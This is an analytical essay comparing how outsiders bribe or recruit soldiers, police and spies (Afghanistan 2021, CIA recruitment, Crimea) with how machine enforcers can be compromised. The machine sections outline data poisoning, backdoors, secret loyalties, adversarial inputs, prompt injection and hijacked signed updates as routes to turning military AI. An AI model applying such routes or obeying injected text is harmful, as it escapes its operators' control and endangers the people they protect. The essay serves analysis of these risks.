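# Bribing and Recruiting Human Enforcers Compared with Compromising Machine Enforcers

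## What it means to turn an enforcer, human or machine

Rulers rely on soldiers, police officers, prison guards and spies to watch, arrest, guard and fight for them, and machines now do some of this work too. The word *enforcer* covers both the people and the machines. An enforcer's *principal* is the person or body it ought to serve, such as a dictator, an elected government or a ministry. *Outsiders* are those outside the principal's chain of command, including rebels, foreign states, criminals and the firms that supply the equipment. To *turn* an enforcer is to make it stop serving its principal.

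Outsiders have tried to turn human enforcers for about as long as armies have existed, mostly through money, safe passage, recruitment and appeals to conscience. They can compromise machines in other ways, such as planting training data, feeding in deceptive inputs, hijacking updates or using the control a supplier keeps over what it has sold. It is still unclear whether machines make a ruler's forces harder to corrupt or only shift the weakness to fewer points, each controlling more of the force.

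### The ruler's problem with his own forces

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party gives a task to another whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully observe. The problem is unusually severe for a ruler, whose agents are armed. He can see whether a patrol went out, but he can hardly tell whether it searched the house. His generals also know that no court will make him deliver the rewards he promised them.

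The last point is what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which forces strong enough to protect the state are also strong enough to seize it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the danger is overstated. In their formal model, officers who plot a coup must expect to fight the state's enemies afterwards, so a strong external threat makes them more loyal. But Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray a ruler without a coup, by declining to stop an uprising, and that a competent army often survives the change of regime intact. He concludes that such an army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top. If he is right, an outsider can go far toward turning the officers by credibly promising them a future under the new regime.

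Rulers also make concessions to keep enforcers loyal in peacetime. Svolik (2013) argues in *Contracting on Violence* that when a dictator needs the army against mass opposition, the army gains bargaining power, which it uses to gain autonomy and a say in policy. Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model the secret police, whose task is to stop opponents before they organise, in *Preventive Repression*. In their model, the ruler is more likely to survive when his agents can only press for political influence than when they can also enrich themselves through corruption, because corruption takes effort away from their work.

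These works mostly concern agents who act for themselves. An outsider comes in through the same gap by making disloyalty the better bargain, and a simple inequality shows the levers. An enforcer stays loyal as long as

*pW* + *V* > *B* − *qF*

Here *W* is what the enforcer will receive only if the ruler stays in power (pay, rank, protection), and *p* is how likely he thinks the ruler is to stay. *V* is how much he values serving for its own sake. *B* is the outsider's offer, *q* is the chance that the ruler catches him, and *F* is the punishment. An outsider can change what the enforcer wants by raising *B* or lowering *V*. Safe passage for the enforcer and his family changes what he fears by lowering *q* and *F*. The outsider can also try to change *p*, the enforcer's belief about whether the ruler will stay in power.

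An enforcer's price for defecting depends heavily on whether he expects the ruler to survive. Suppose *W* is worth ten years' pay, *V* is zero, and the expected punishment *qF* is one year's pay. An enforcer who gives the ruler a 90 per cent chance of survival will want more than ten years' pay to defect. If he puts the chance at 10 per cent, he will defect for anything above two years' pay, though only his estimate has changed. That estimate depends partly on what his colleagues do, so each defection lowers *p* for those who remain. This is how a *cascade* starts, a run of defections in which each makes the next more likely.

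### Neutralised, informing, redirected

There are three degrees of turning an enforcer. A *neutralised* enforcer stops acting, as when an army stays in its barracks while a crowd takes the palace, or when a soldier surrenders.

An *informing* enforcer passes information to the outsider. *What Star Wars can teach us about the loyalty of robots* (Roberts, 2016) describes the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko, who flew his secret MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976 with its technical manual. American analysts took the aircraft apart.

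A *redirected* enforcer acts for the outsider. Roberts's example is Benedict Arnold, an American general in the War of Independence who defected, became a British brigadier general and led troops against his former side.

Being neutralised is the least demanding for a human enforcer, because doing nothing is easy to excuse. A redirected enforcer has to carry out a new master's orders while the old one is watching, or escape first, as Arnold did.

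### Machine enforcers in late 2026

Almost no machine does all of a soldier's or police officer's job. A camera network compares the faces it films with a watchlist and alerts an officer, who makes the stop. Targeting software sorts sensor data and proposes targets for a commander to approve. Drones range from remotely piloted aircraft to small ones whose software steers the last stretch to the target.

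Language models, AI systems that take in and produce text, are the newest addition. By early May 2026 the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put advanced AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) says the purpose is to combine data and support decisions. Within nine months of the launch of GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, over 1.7 million of its more than three million personnel had used it, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, which describes the latest additions as aids for planning, logistics and administration. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on a talk by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the platform has more than 100,000 custom AI agents.

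Much of this is office work, and a model that drafts transport requests is an enforcer only in a loose sense. A model that picks out which intercepted messages deserve attention would do part of a spy's job, even if an analyst reads the result. While people still review the machine's work and make the decisions, an outsider who turns it mostly gains the ability to hide information from them or mislead them, but does not yet control their weapons.

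### How a model is made, and where an outsider can reach it

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers, its *weights*. In training, a program repeatedly shows it an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, an enormous number of times over. A face-matching model trains on labelled photographs. A language model trains first on predicting the next word in a huge body of text, then on examples and ratings of the behaviour its developers want. Nobody writes the rules the model ends up following or can reliably work them out from the weights. This makes *data poisoning*, the planting of material in the training data, hard to spot afterwards. It can leave a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, or perhaps a *secret loyalty*, an undisclosed disposition to advance some actor's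 interests.

Deploying a model means copying its weights to a data centre or a drone, where they run alongside ordinary software such as camera drivers, radio links and user accounts. An outsider can break into that software or pay someone who has a password. Machines that run the same model or software form a *fleet*, and they share any flaws in it.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, and it responds to whatever input arrives. A camera's input is the scene in front of it, and an *adversarial input*, such as a printed pattern on a jacket, can cause a misreading. A language model's input is the prompt, which combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has fetched. The model cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from those a stranger has hidden in one of the documents. Text that gets a model to break its rules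 is called a *jailbreak* when the user sends it and a *prompt injection* when it is in material the model reads. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some service members have told reporters they worry that the cached search results GenAI.mil's Google model uses by default could corrupt its answers.

Updates are the last point of entry. Developers repair faults by changing the software or training the weights further, then send the new version to the whole fleet. *Code signing* protects this step. The developer attaches a cryptographic signature to each update, and the machines install only updates that carry it. Anyone who controls the signing key can therefore sign software that every machine will accept. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is trying out AI agents on parts of the paperwork for approving software to run on its networks, so one model's output may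 come to influence which other software is approved. A principal can also replace a model outright. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

### The claim that nobody can buy a machine

The case for machine loyalty starts with the fact that human soldiers tire, panic and disobey. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed replacing some of them with autonomous weapons under an "ethical governor", software that would hold each weapon to the laws of war and its rules of engagement. *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015) sets out this case in order to attack it. In another article, Klincewicz lists the supposed advantages of such weapons: they feel no stress, fatigue or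 pain, and they will not disobey orders.

Arkin was writing about war crimes, but his reasoning also applies to corruption. A drone has no salary for an outsider to top up, no family to threaten or fly to safety, and no expectations about who will win, so none of the terms in the inequality above apply to it.

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), AI systems that replace officials of any kind do not, "if successfully controlled", build their own power bases, take part in corruption or defy authority out of conviction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that even a dictator now needs supporters who could abandon him, and that an automated army and police force would remove that need. He could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing his workforce with fresh copies.

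The condition "if successfully controlled" is crucial here, because an outsider's aim is to break that control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that strong states hold their servants through loyalty, honour and sacrifice, backed by treason law, and that none of these can motivate an algorithm except as a simulation. A machine that is immune to bribes is therefore immune to deterrence as well. A conscript who receives a forged order to fire on his own town may balk at it. A machine that accepts the forgery as genuine has only the refusals its developers built in, and an outsider can try to talk a language model out of those. Outsiders can also still try to bribe the engineers who build and update the machine, or threaten their families.

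### The claim that anyone's machine can be hijacked

Klincewicz argues that the abilities a weapon needs to fight ethically would also make it critically vulnerable to hacking. The weapon must work out which of the countless facts about a battlefield matter to its decision, and do so in time to act. Philosophers call this the frame problem. It must also represent the scene well enough to tell a civilian from a fighter in disguise. Software that does both will be enormously complex, and complex software has more bugs, which give intruders a way in. His example is the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it set memory aside for and an attacker hides commands in the excess. He concludes that the risk outweighs the benefit of soldiers who never disobey.

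The early steps of the argument are sound, but they don't establish its conclusion. A bug helps an attacker only if they can find and reach it, and the number of bugs doesn't show whether they can. Klincewicz acknowledges in a note that he assumes the comparison of risks. He also leaves out machine learning, which today's face-matching systems and language models use. Their behaviour depends more on weights than on lines of code, so his link between complexity and bugs applies mainly to the software around the weights. The weights have their own weaknesses, which ordinary debugging will not find.

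His cases are also less severe than his thesis suggests. Militants in Iraq intercepted and recorded the camera feeds of American Predator drones, which counts as informing. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran. Roberts says that Iran claimed to have lured it down with fake GPS signals and that American experts doubted this. Iran did end up with a nearly intact aircraft, and later with a squadron of copies, so the original was at least neutralised. Neither writer cites a machine that fought for its captor.

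Roberts asks whether a military machine could be "encouraged, reprogrammed or hacked to defect", and leaves the question open. "Encouraged" must have looked the most fanciful of the three in 2016, but it no longer is, because text alone can now change what a language model does.

Both writers consider cutting the machine's communications as a remedy. Klincewicz concedes that this would make a weapon very hard to hijack, but it would also make the weapon something like an artillery shell that picks its own target, which is useful in a desert or at sea and much less useful where conditions change quickly. Cutting communications also doesn't protect against a backdoor introduced during training or a deceptive object placed in front of the sensors, and the principal who does it can no longer recall or repair the machine himself.

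MacAskill and Moorhouse consider future forces run by AI systems, which could be compromised through political subversion, backdoors, instructions secretly inserted by insiders, or cyberattack. The attacker might be a foreign enemy, the firm that built the force, or a leader already in office. They note that cyberattack is especially attractive to an enemy because it can give him control of the force, while other kinds of warfare only disable it. This is a forecast about armies that do not yet exist, but it explains why the debate about machines gives so much weight to redirection. An intruder who takes command of a fleet needs no one's consent, whereas a bribed colonel brings over only the men who will follow him.

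### Yardsticks for comparing the routes

Six yardsticks make it possible to set a bribe beside a poisoned dataset.

| Yardstick | Human enforcer | Machine enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A channel to the person, and enough trust that he believes the offer | A way to the training data, the sensors, the network, the prompt or the update channel |
| Cost | The payment, protection afterwards, the risk to the go-between | Skilled labour, equipment, sometimes a bribe to an insider |
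| Number turned | One person, a unit that follows its commander, or more in a cascade | One device, or every machine in the fleet |
| Degree of turning | Neutralised, informing or redirected | The same three |
| Chance of detection | The target may report the offer; colleagues may notice a change | Logs and tests may expose the attack; a backdoor can lie silent until its trigger appears |
| Ease of repair | Dismissals, new recruits, a slow return of trust | A patch, retraining, or *rollback* to an earlier version that the principal believes to be clean |

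A method that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another. Offers to a hundred officers may turn more of them than an offer to one, but they are also more likely to reach someone who reports them. Cost is hard to judge without knowing how many enforcers were turned and to what degree. The risk of detection also differs between machines and humans, because an outsider with a copy of a model can rehearse an attack on it in private as often as he likes, while every approach to an officer reveals the plan to someone who may refuse.

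## Bribes and negotiated surrender: the Afghan forces in 2021

Between 2002 and 2021 the United States spent nearly $90 billion on an army, an air force and a police force for the Afghan government. These forces' main enemy was the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled the country until an American-led invasion in 2001. On 6 August 2021 the Taliban began taking provincial capitals, and within ten days they held 33 of the 34 provinces. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) is the American office that audited the spending. According to its report *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), local officials, tribal elders and commanders negotiated the surrender of most districts and provinces rather than losing them in battle.

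The usual risk that an officer will report the offer hardly mattered to the Taliban, because they mostly approached commanders whose posts they had already surrounded. If a commander refused, they could attack or phone him again.

### How the Taliban obtained a surrender

The process usually began with a siege. The government had spread its forces over hundreds of checkpoints and small outposts to show that it held the countryside, and few could help each other. The Taliban cut the roads between them, so food and ammunition had to come by helicopter, and often none came. A woman from Jaghatu, in Ghazni province, told researchers that the soldiers there had been surrounded for a week and were drinking rainwater. When the Taliban attacked, the soldiers held out for an hour and a half.

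Many of the men had also gone months without wages. In an August 2021 Washington Post report, reprinted by the Press Herald, police officers from the front line in Kandahar said they had not been paid for six to nine months. The promise of future pay had therefore lost much of its value to them before anyone made them an offer.

The Taliban used Invitation and Guidance Committees to contact government forces. *Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender*, a New York Times report published in the Irish Times in May 2021, describes how they worked. Committee leaders or Taliban commanders phoned the head of a surrounded post, and sometimes his family, while village elders went to the post in person. A soldier who had handed over his rifle could not make the Taliban keep their word, but an elder who would go on living nearby, unlike a caller, could at least vouch for it. The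 governor of Laghman province complained that many of these elders were Taliban supporters whom the Taliban had picked for the job.

The Taliban's main offer was to spare the men's lives in exchange for the outpost, its weapons and its ammunition. They also offered safe passage and forgiveness for past service. In several cases they gave the men civilian clothes and money, typically about $130 each, and sent them home. Some offers included protection from government punishment. Imam Shah Zafari, a district police chief in Wardak province, said the Taliban called him more than ten times before he surrendered on 11 May. They drove him home to Kabul, and a committee member then phoned to say the government would not jail him, because the Taliban had enough influence inside it to get him released.

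The Taliban made their threats more effective by targeting families. Fida Pirzada, a former provincial police chief, told SIGAR that the Taliban would ask elders where a police chief came from. If he served in Wardak but came from Faryab, on the other side of the country, the Taliban in Faryab put pressure on his relatives there. Pirzada also recalled giving one of his officers an award a few days before Kabul fell. The Taliban heard about it and phoned the officer, threatening to kill his father unless he left Wardak immediately. The officer left. The Taliban also offered relatives money. A police sergeant in Kabul told VICE's *‘Money or Bullets’* that some of his officers left after their fathers called from Balkh province, where the Taliban had promised the fathers money if their sons quit.

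At the handover the committees filmed the men promising never to rejoin the security forces, wrote down phone numbers and the names of relatives, and vowed to kill anyone who went back. The Taliban also used surrenders as propaganda, and later in the summer their spokesmen posted many pictures of captured weapons and police headquarters on social media. News of a surrender in one valley therefore reached many others. Some commanders saw how the calls were affecting their men and refused to speak to elders at all.

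The Taliban did not always honor these deals. Some of the men who surrendered went home unharmed, but Human Rights Watch found that 47 former members of the forces who had surrendered or been captured died or went missing between 15 August and 31 October 2021. By then the Taliban ruled the country and had much less need for anyone to trust their offers.

### Seven outposts in Laghman

In early May 2021, as American troops began their final withdrawal, Taliban fighters besieged seven outposts in the farmland of Laghman, a province east of Kabul. The Irish Times reports that the posts were out of ammunition and short of food, and that some of the police in them had not been paid for five months. Elders told those inside that they could surrender or die. A different group of elders negotiated with each commander, and the talks lasted ten days.

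Nabi Sarwar Khadim, one of the elders, said the elders told the men that their situation was bad and no reinforcements were coming. They guaranteed the men's lives only verbally. By the middle of the month all seven posts had surrendered. At least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and equipment and travelled safely to the provincial centre, which the government still held. Nobody reported any payment for these seven posts.

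The Taliban had neutralised these men without recruiting them, and some were soon available to the government again. Laghman's governor said that 60 of the police who had surrendered were ready to help retake the posts, which he expected to have back within a month. A few hours later, on 19 May, the nearby district centre of Dawlat Shah surrendered without resistance. By the next morning, five more outposts in Alishing district had done the same. Elders had arranged a 30-day ceasefire in neighbouring Alingar on 17 May, which freed Taliban fighters to move against Alishing. The Taliban broke the ceasefire after four days.

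Wahidullah Zindani, a police commander a few miles from the seven posts, refused to surrender. He had nine men with a rifle each, one machine gun and one grenade launcher. Three nearby outposts had already surrendered, and a Taliban commander kept phoning him to demand that he surrender too. Four days after he told reporters that he would fight on, the Taliban overran his post, killed one officer and captured the rest. They then released a video in which one of his men, lying wounded, had to answer a commander's mocking questions about his vow never to give up the post.

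### From villages to provincial capitals

Local deals, often short ceasefires, had been part of the war for years. They changed after February 2020, when the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, to withdraw all its troops and contractors. The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement. According to the Washington Post report in the Press Herald, the deals that led to the collapse began around then, in rural villages, with some of the government's lowest-ranking officials. Afghan officials often called these deals ceasefires, but an Afghan officer and an American official said the Taliban were offering money for weapons.

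Over the next year and a half the negotiations moved up to districts and then to provincial capitals. They sped up after 14 April 2021, when President Biden announced that the withdrawal would go ahead by September. In May at least 26 outposts and bases surrendered after talks in just four provinces (Laghman, Baghlan, Wardak and Ghazni). Four of the surrendered sites were district centres with their own police and intelligence chiefs. On 22 June the Taliban took the main border crossing with Tajikistan without firing a shot and gained its customs revenue, worth millions of dollars a day.

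By August the Taliban were negotiating the surrender of cities. In Kunduz, elders spent days mediating the surrender of the last government base. In Herat, after a single night of talks, the governor resigned and hundreds of troops surrendered, along with senior officials of the Interior Ministry and the intelligence service. The governor of Ghazni left his province under Taliban protection, and the government arrested him on the way to Kabul.

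The Taliban gained far more from each of the later deals. A village agreement disarmed a few dozen men, whereas a governor or corps commander could surrender people who had no part in the talks and wanted to keep fighting. At Spin Boldak, on the border with Pakistan, some policemen kept shooting until the Taliban told them through loudspeakers that their commanders had already surrendered. A special forces officer at a border crossing in Kandahar province said his commander ordered the unit not to fire. The border police beside them surrendered at once, and the special forces put on civilian clothes and fled.

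### What the money bought

Witnesses reported small sums. In addition to the about $130 that men received in the spring, the Taliban offered police 5,000 afghanis for travel expenses, a former Afghan official told SIGAR. A police commander in Kandahar said the going rate was $150 for anyone who would surrender and join the Taliban, and he asked a reporter whether the price had changed. His men leaned forward to hear the answer. This offer required men to change sides, while most of the others only required them to go home.

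The best description of an actual payment comes from the Kabul sergeant who spoke to VICE. Officers had paid thousands of dollars to be posted to his station, near one of the city's main gates, because they could take so many bribes there. As other cities fell, the senior officers stopped coming in to collect them. On 15 August, after the president had fled, the sergeant was the highest-ranking man left. A Taliban commander from his home village phoned and told him to wait. Twenty minutes later a new commander arrived and gave him about $500, which came to 5,000 afghanis (about $68) for each remaining man.

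It is hard to call this a bribe in the usual sense, because the men had no government left to betray. Their superiors had deserted earlier, when their own income was about to end. The payment probably made the handover quieter, but it cannot explain why the station had stopped working.

Some payments went the other way. A former air force pilot told SIGAR that Afghan commanders gave the Taliban ammunition, vehicles and money. Pirzada said that officers looked for Taliban contacts so they could exchange munitions for their lives, and that handing over a district "became a business". These exchanges suggest that survival was the most valuable thing the Taliban could offer, and that cash was usually a small extra.

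The interviews are limited evidence about money. SIGAR conducted more than 40 and reviewed over 100 older ones, but it could not work inside Afghanistan, and the Pentagon and the State Department denied it access to their staff. Most of the Afghans it quotes were senior officials explaining a defeat in which they had taken part. They had reason to say that others had sold out, while men who took money had reason to say that they had no choice. The newspaper accounts depend largely on anonymous witnesses, and SIGAR's description of the Laghman surrenders comes from the same New York Times report that the Irish Times carried, so the two do not confirm each other.

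Together, the interviews make it very likely that the Taliban offered cash in many places. They cannot show how many men accepted, how much the Taliban spent in total, or how many men would have fought if nobody had offered them anything. Judging by the Laghman posts, a siege and a credible promise of safety could be enough without payment.

### The other causes of the collapse

SIGAR lists six short-term causes of the collapse and puts the American decision to withdraw first, because it changed every later decision by the Americans, the Afghan government and the Taliban. The other five are the drop in American military support, the Afghan forces' failure to become self-sufficient, President Ashraf Ghani's frequent changes of commanders and appointment of loyalists, the lack of a national security plan, and the Taliban's skill in exploiting these conditions. Bribes and negotiated surrenders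 fall under the last cause.

SIGAR also lists eight systemic causes that go back much further. The United States allowed too little time to build the forces, and no single country or agency was responsible for building them. Advisers arrived poorly trained and soon rotated out, and nobody measured progress properly. Corruption weakened the army and police. American training and procurement left them dependent on American methods and equipment. Recruitment worsened ethnic tensions, and the police never became good at protecting people from crime.

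The order of the causes is SIGAR's judgement, and the Pentagon disputed some of its conclusions. The earlier causes made the Taliban's offers more attractive, and the clearest example is the reduction in American air support. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, and nearly half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the Doha agreement. Sami Sadat, who commanded an army corps in the south, said that under the new rules American aircraft would engage only Taliban fighters who were actively shooting within 150 metres of a checkpoint. The Taliban could stop shooting, wait until the aircraft left to refuel, and start again. They could also gather in large groups around isolated posts, which would have been very dangerous for them a year earlier.

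The Afghan air force could not fill the gap, because it depended on foreign contractors for maintenance. Afghan mechanics did at most 40 per cent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft. They knew the Soviet-made Mi-17 helicopter well and might have been able to maintain it alone by 2019, but the Pentagon was replacing it with the more complicated American Black Hawk. That change pushed the expected date of self-sufficiency back to at least 2030. Between April and June 2021, three-quarters of the contracted mechanics left. Hibatullah Alizai, the last army chief, said contractors could repair a damaged Black Hawk within a day, but after June the aircraft had to go to Dubai for weeks or months. Sadat said 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months.

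The contractors had also run the computer system that tracked the supplies in each depot. After they left, Afghan officials had almost no way to look this up. So the elders were often right when they told hungry men that nobody was coming to help them.

Ghani's appointments also made it easier for the Taliban to find commanders willing to negotiate. In mid-2020 his national security adviser replaced about 100 of the 364 district police commanders, many of them with young officers who had no ties to the area. Hekmat Karzai, a former deputy foreign minister, said that the newcomers immediately began making deals with the Taliban. By 2021 Ghani had also replaced almost all the corps commanders. Several people told SIGAR that he feared a coup and chose men for their loyalty to him. Sadat, a rival officer with his own record to defend, said that Ghani picked one general for his family connections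 and that this general was the first corps commander to surrender with all his equipment. His account fits Paine's point that an army can betray a ruler without a coup.

Corruption had meanwhile left many posts with fewer men than official records showed, so the Taliban had fewer to bribe. Commanders kept "ghost soldiers" on the payroll, men who had died, deserted or never existed, and pocketed their wages. The former finance minister Khalid Payenda claimed that ghosts made up at least 80 per cent of the 300,000 troops on the books. Some former officers said that a computerised pay system had largely solved the problem in the army, though a SIGAR audit found serious failings in that system. The true strength of the forces is still unknown. Shortly before the collapse, one Afghan official reportedly learned that 700 police officers were defending Kandahar city, not the 14,000 he had believed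 were there.

The withdrawal of foreign troops does not always bring down a government so quickly. Thomas Barfield, an American scholar of Afghanistan, pointed out to SIGAR that President Najibullah's government survived for years after the Soviet army left. He credited Najibullah's leadership, though Soviet aid also continued after the withdrawal. In 2021, by contrast, the Afghan forces lost their air cover and their mechanics when the foreign troops left.

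### Units that fought on

Some Afghan forces did fight. A former deputy defence minister put the forces' losses between 1 July and 15 August 2021 at 4,000 dead and 1,000 missing. On 16 June the Taliban surrounded and killed about two dozen special forces soldiers in Faryab, including a well-known field commander. In Logar, south of Kabul, Governor Abdul Qayom Rahimi said he refused several demands to surrender and fought in his office with 40 men, 12 of whom were still alive when the Taliban captured him.

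By the time the Taliban reached Kabul, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The seventh, the 215th Corps in Helmand, kept fighting for two days after the president fled, until it was ordered to stop. Alizai said that the army had sent extra support to Helmand because it expected the province to fall first. The reinforcements may have helped the corps hold out, but a single case is not enough to separate their effect from that of the corps's officers. Mass surrenders also occurred elsewhere in Helmand that summer.

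The air force kept flying until very late. One squadron commander told SIGAR that he arrived in Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the capital. The next day, once the president had gone, anyone who could fly an aircraft left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. These pilots had kept serving without much hope of victory, and they left because they no longer had anyone to serve.

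### How one surrender leads to the next

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of such runs in 1978, using riots as his main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before he does. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

In a hypothetical force of 100 commanders, 99 will each surrender once a certain number of others have, and their thresholds run from 1 to 99. If the Taliban bribe the hundredth to surrender, the commander with a threshold of 1 follows, then the commander with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have surrendered. If the lowest threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the same bribe produces only one surrender, because no other commander will follow just one.

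In symbols, let *n* be the number of commanders who have surrendered so far, and let *F*(*n*) be the number of unbribed commanders whose threshold is *n* or lower. The total after the next round is

1 + *F*(*n*)

In the first army, *F*(*n*) equals *n*, so the total grows by one each round until it reaches 100. In the second, *F*(1) is zero and the total stays at 1.

The two armies have almost the same average threshold, 50 in the first and 50.01 in the second. An inspector who measured average morale would see no difference, although the first army is about to vanish and the second will lose a single post. American assessments of the Afghan forces did not measure morale, and officials badly overestimated how long the forces would last. In the model, a second bribe can also achieve far more than the first. In the second army, where the run stopped at one, bribing any other commander brings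 the total to two, and everyone else then follows.

A commander's threshold depends on what he stands to gain by staying loyal, so the other causes of the collapse belong in the model too. To illustrate this with made-up figures in the previous section's inequality, suppose a commander expects ten years' pay if the government survives and places no value on serving for its own sake. The Taliban's offer, including his safety, is worth five years' pay to him, and the expected punishment for taking it is worth one. He will stay loyal while he thinks the government's chance of survival is above 40 per cent. If he starts at 90 per cent and loses one percentage point of confidence with each surrender, his threshold is 50 surrenders. Suppose the Taliban's offer stays the same but the government stops paying reliably, so that he values his future pay at only five years' pay. His threshold falls to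 10. If the Americans also leave and his starting estimate drops to 60 per cent, he will accept the same offer before anyone else has surrendered.

There is some direct evidence that surrenders influenced other commanders in this way. A former senior official told SIGAR about police who took the 5,000 afghanis and left their posts. The soldiers nearby assumed the police had made a deal and that they themselves would be slaughtered, so they ran too, though the Taliban had not paid them. After the surrender in Herat, an Interior Ministry officer in Kabul asked what a small person like him should do if his superiors behaved like that.

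The model leaves out two other reasons why posts might fall one after another. The American withdrawal affected every commander at the same time, so many might have given up in the same month even if they had known nothing about each other. Each captured post also gave the Taliban weapons, opened roads and freed fighters for the next siege, which left neighbouring garrisons weaker as well as more frightened. The surviving accounts do not show how much each contributed to the collapse. The Taliban also exploited rumours, telling commanders that the Americans had secretly agreed to hand over their districts. Even a false report of a surrender can count toward a commander's threshold.

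Afghan commanders had changed sides in large numbers before. David Barno, a retired general who commanded US forces in the country from 2003 to 2005, told SIGAR that after the 2001 invasion everyone switched overnight. He attributed this to a distinctive cultural trait, but a commander in any culture has good reason to make a deal if he expects to lose and expects his neighbours to think the same.

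The same army began to collapse in 2015, but the collapse stopped. The Taliban captured Kunduz, the first provincial capital to fall since 2001, and the 215th Corps, which would hold out longest in 2021, fell apart in Helmand. The United States sent special forces and aircraft, helped retake Kunduz after 15 days and postponed its withdrawal. Commanders elsewhere could see that a post in trouble might still get help. By the summer of 2021 the government had only its own commandos to send. They carried supplies for at most 72 hours, but corps commanders often kept them at checkpoints for much longer.

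## Recruiting officers before an invasion

The Taliban usually phoned a commander after they had surrounded his post. An intelligence service that wants officers to help with an invasion has to approach them years before it, while they are safe, are being paid and can easily report the offer. Spies call the person they recruit an *agent* and the intelligence officer who directs him a *handler*.

### The recruitment cycle

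The CIA divides recruiting and running an agent into six stages: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either passing the agent to a new handler or breaking off contact. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the agency's journal, Burkett compares this cycle with the instructions that American officers received in the Second World War.

Spotting means finding people whose jobs give them access to something the service wants, such as war plans or a say in appointments. The recruiter then assesses a candidate's character, politics, religion and weaknesses, ideally before they meet. Developing is the slow stage, when the recruiter builds a relationship and tests the candidate's reactions. The wartime instructions told recruiters to sound a man out with half-suggestions, let any concrete proposal come from him, and leave themselves a way out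 if he refused. Half-suggestions also give him little to report. The recruiter asks outright only after this stage. Handling covers everything afterwards, including training, tasks, payment and secret meetings.

CIA officers traditionally list the motives for spying as money, ideology, compromise (meaning blackmail) and ego. Money is the most common motive among Americans caught spying. In a Defense Department study that Burkett cites, 47 per cent of the spies in the first three decades after 1947 said they did it for money, as did 74 per cent of those exposed in the 1980s. But paid spies may be easier to catch. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, earned under $70,000 a year but paid over $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar to work. Ana Montes, an American military intelligence analyst who believed in Cuba's cause, spied for it without a salary for more than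 16 years.

CIA training discourages coercion because a blackmailed agent is resentful, does just enough to avoid punishment and may turn on his handler. Appealing to an officer's ego is more useful. If his superiors have passed him over for promotion, he may want to hurt them, and the handler can give him the praise they withheld.

Burkett thinks these four motives better explain why agents start spying than why they continue for years. Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 planning a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and told him that his safety was now the KGB's only concern. To protect him, Cherkashin said, the KGB needed to know which of its own people could report him to the CIA. Ames wrote out a list of names and kept spying until his arrest nine years later.

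A service can also leave an agent idle until the invasion begins. *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities* (Riehle, 2024) describes a former Ukrainian police officer whom the FSB, Russia's main security service, recruited at the border in 2019. His handler contacted him only after the invasion of February 2022, to ask for the exact position of the regional government building in Kharkiv. The FSB promised to move him to Russia if the attack succeeded. A rocket hit the building in March, and Ukrainian officers arrested him before he could leave.

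### How it differs from a battlefield bribe

A commander who surrenders an outpost betrays his side once, and the besiegers can see that he has done it. A recruited officer has to stay in his job and keep deceiving his colleagues, because the service is paying for his access. Even a small risk of discovery adds up over the years. At 10 per cent a year, an agent has a slightly less than even chance of lasting seven years.

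The work therefore takes much longer and reaches far fewer people than the Taliban's phone calls did. Riehle reports that the FSB first contacted Vasiliy Mekheda, a staff member in the Ukrainian cabinet's secretariat, as early as 2007. Mekheda spied with some interruptions until his arrest in June 2022. He was more useful in his job than he would have been if he had surrendered, because he could supply information for years. A more senior agent could also suppress a warning or choose who got a sensitive post.

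### Crimea in 2014

In February 2014 protesters drove Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, from power. Russian troops without insignia then occupied Crimea, where Russia's Black Sea Fleet was already based, and the Ukrainian forces there hardly resisted. Russia annexed the peninsula in March.

The best figures come from the Ukrainian government's later replies to a member of parliament. UNIAN's *Third of Ukraine troops choose to move to mainland after Crimea annexation* gives the defence ministry's count, and UAWire's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry* adds the count for the SBU, Ukraine's domestic security service.

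| Group | In Crimea on 1 March 2014 | Reached mainland Ukraine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military officers | 4,637 | 1,649 | 36% |
| Other military ranks | 8,831 | 2,342 | 27% |
| SBU staff | 1,619 | 217 | 13% |

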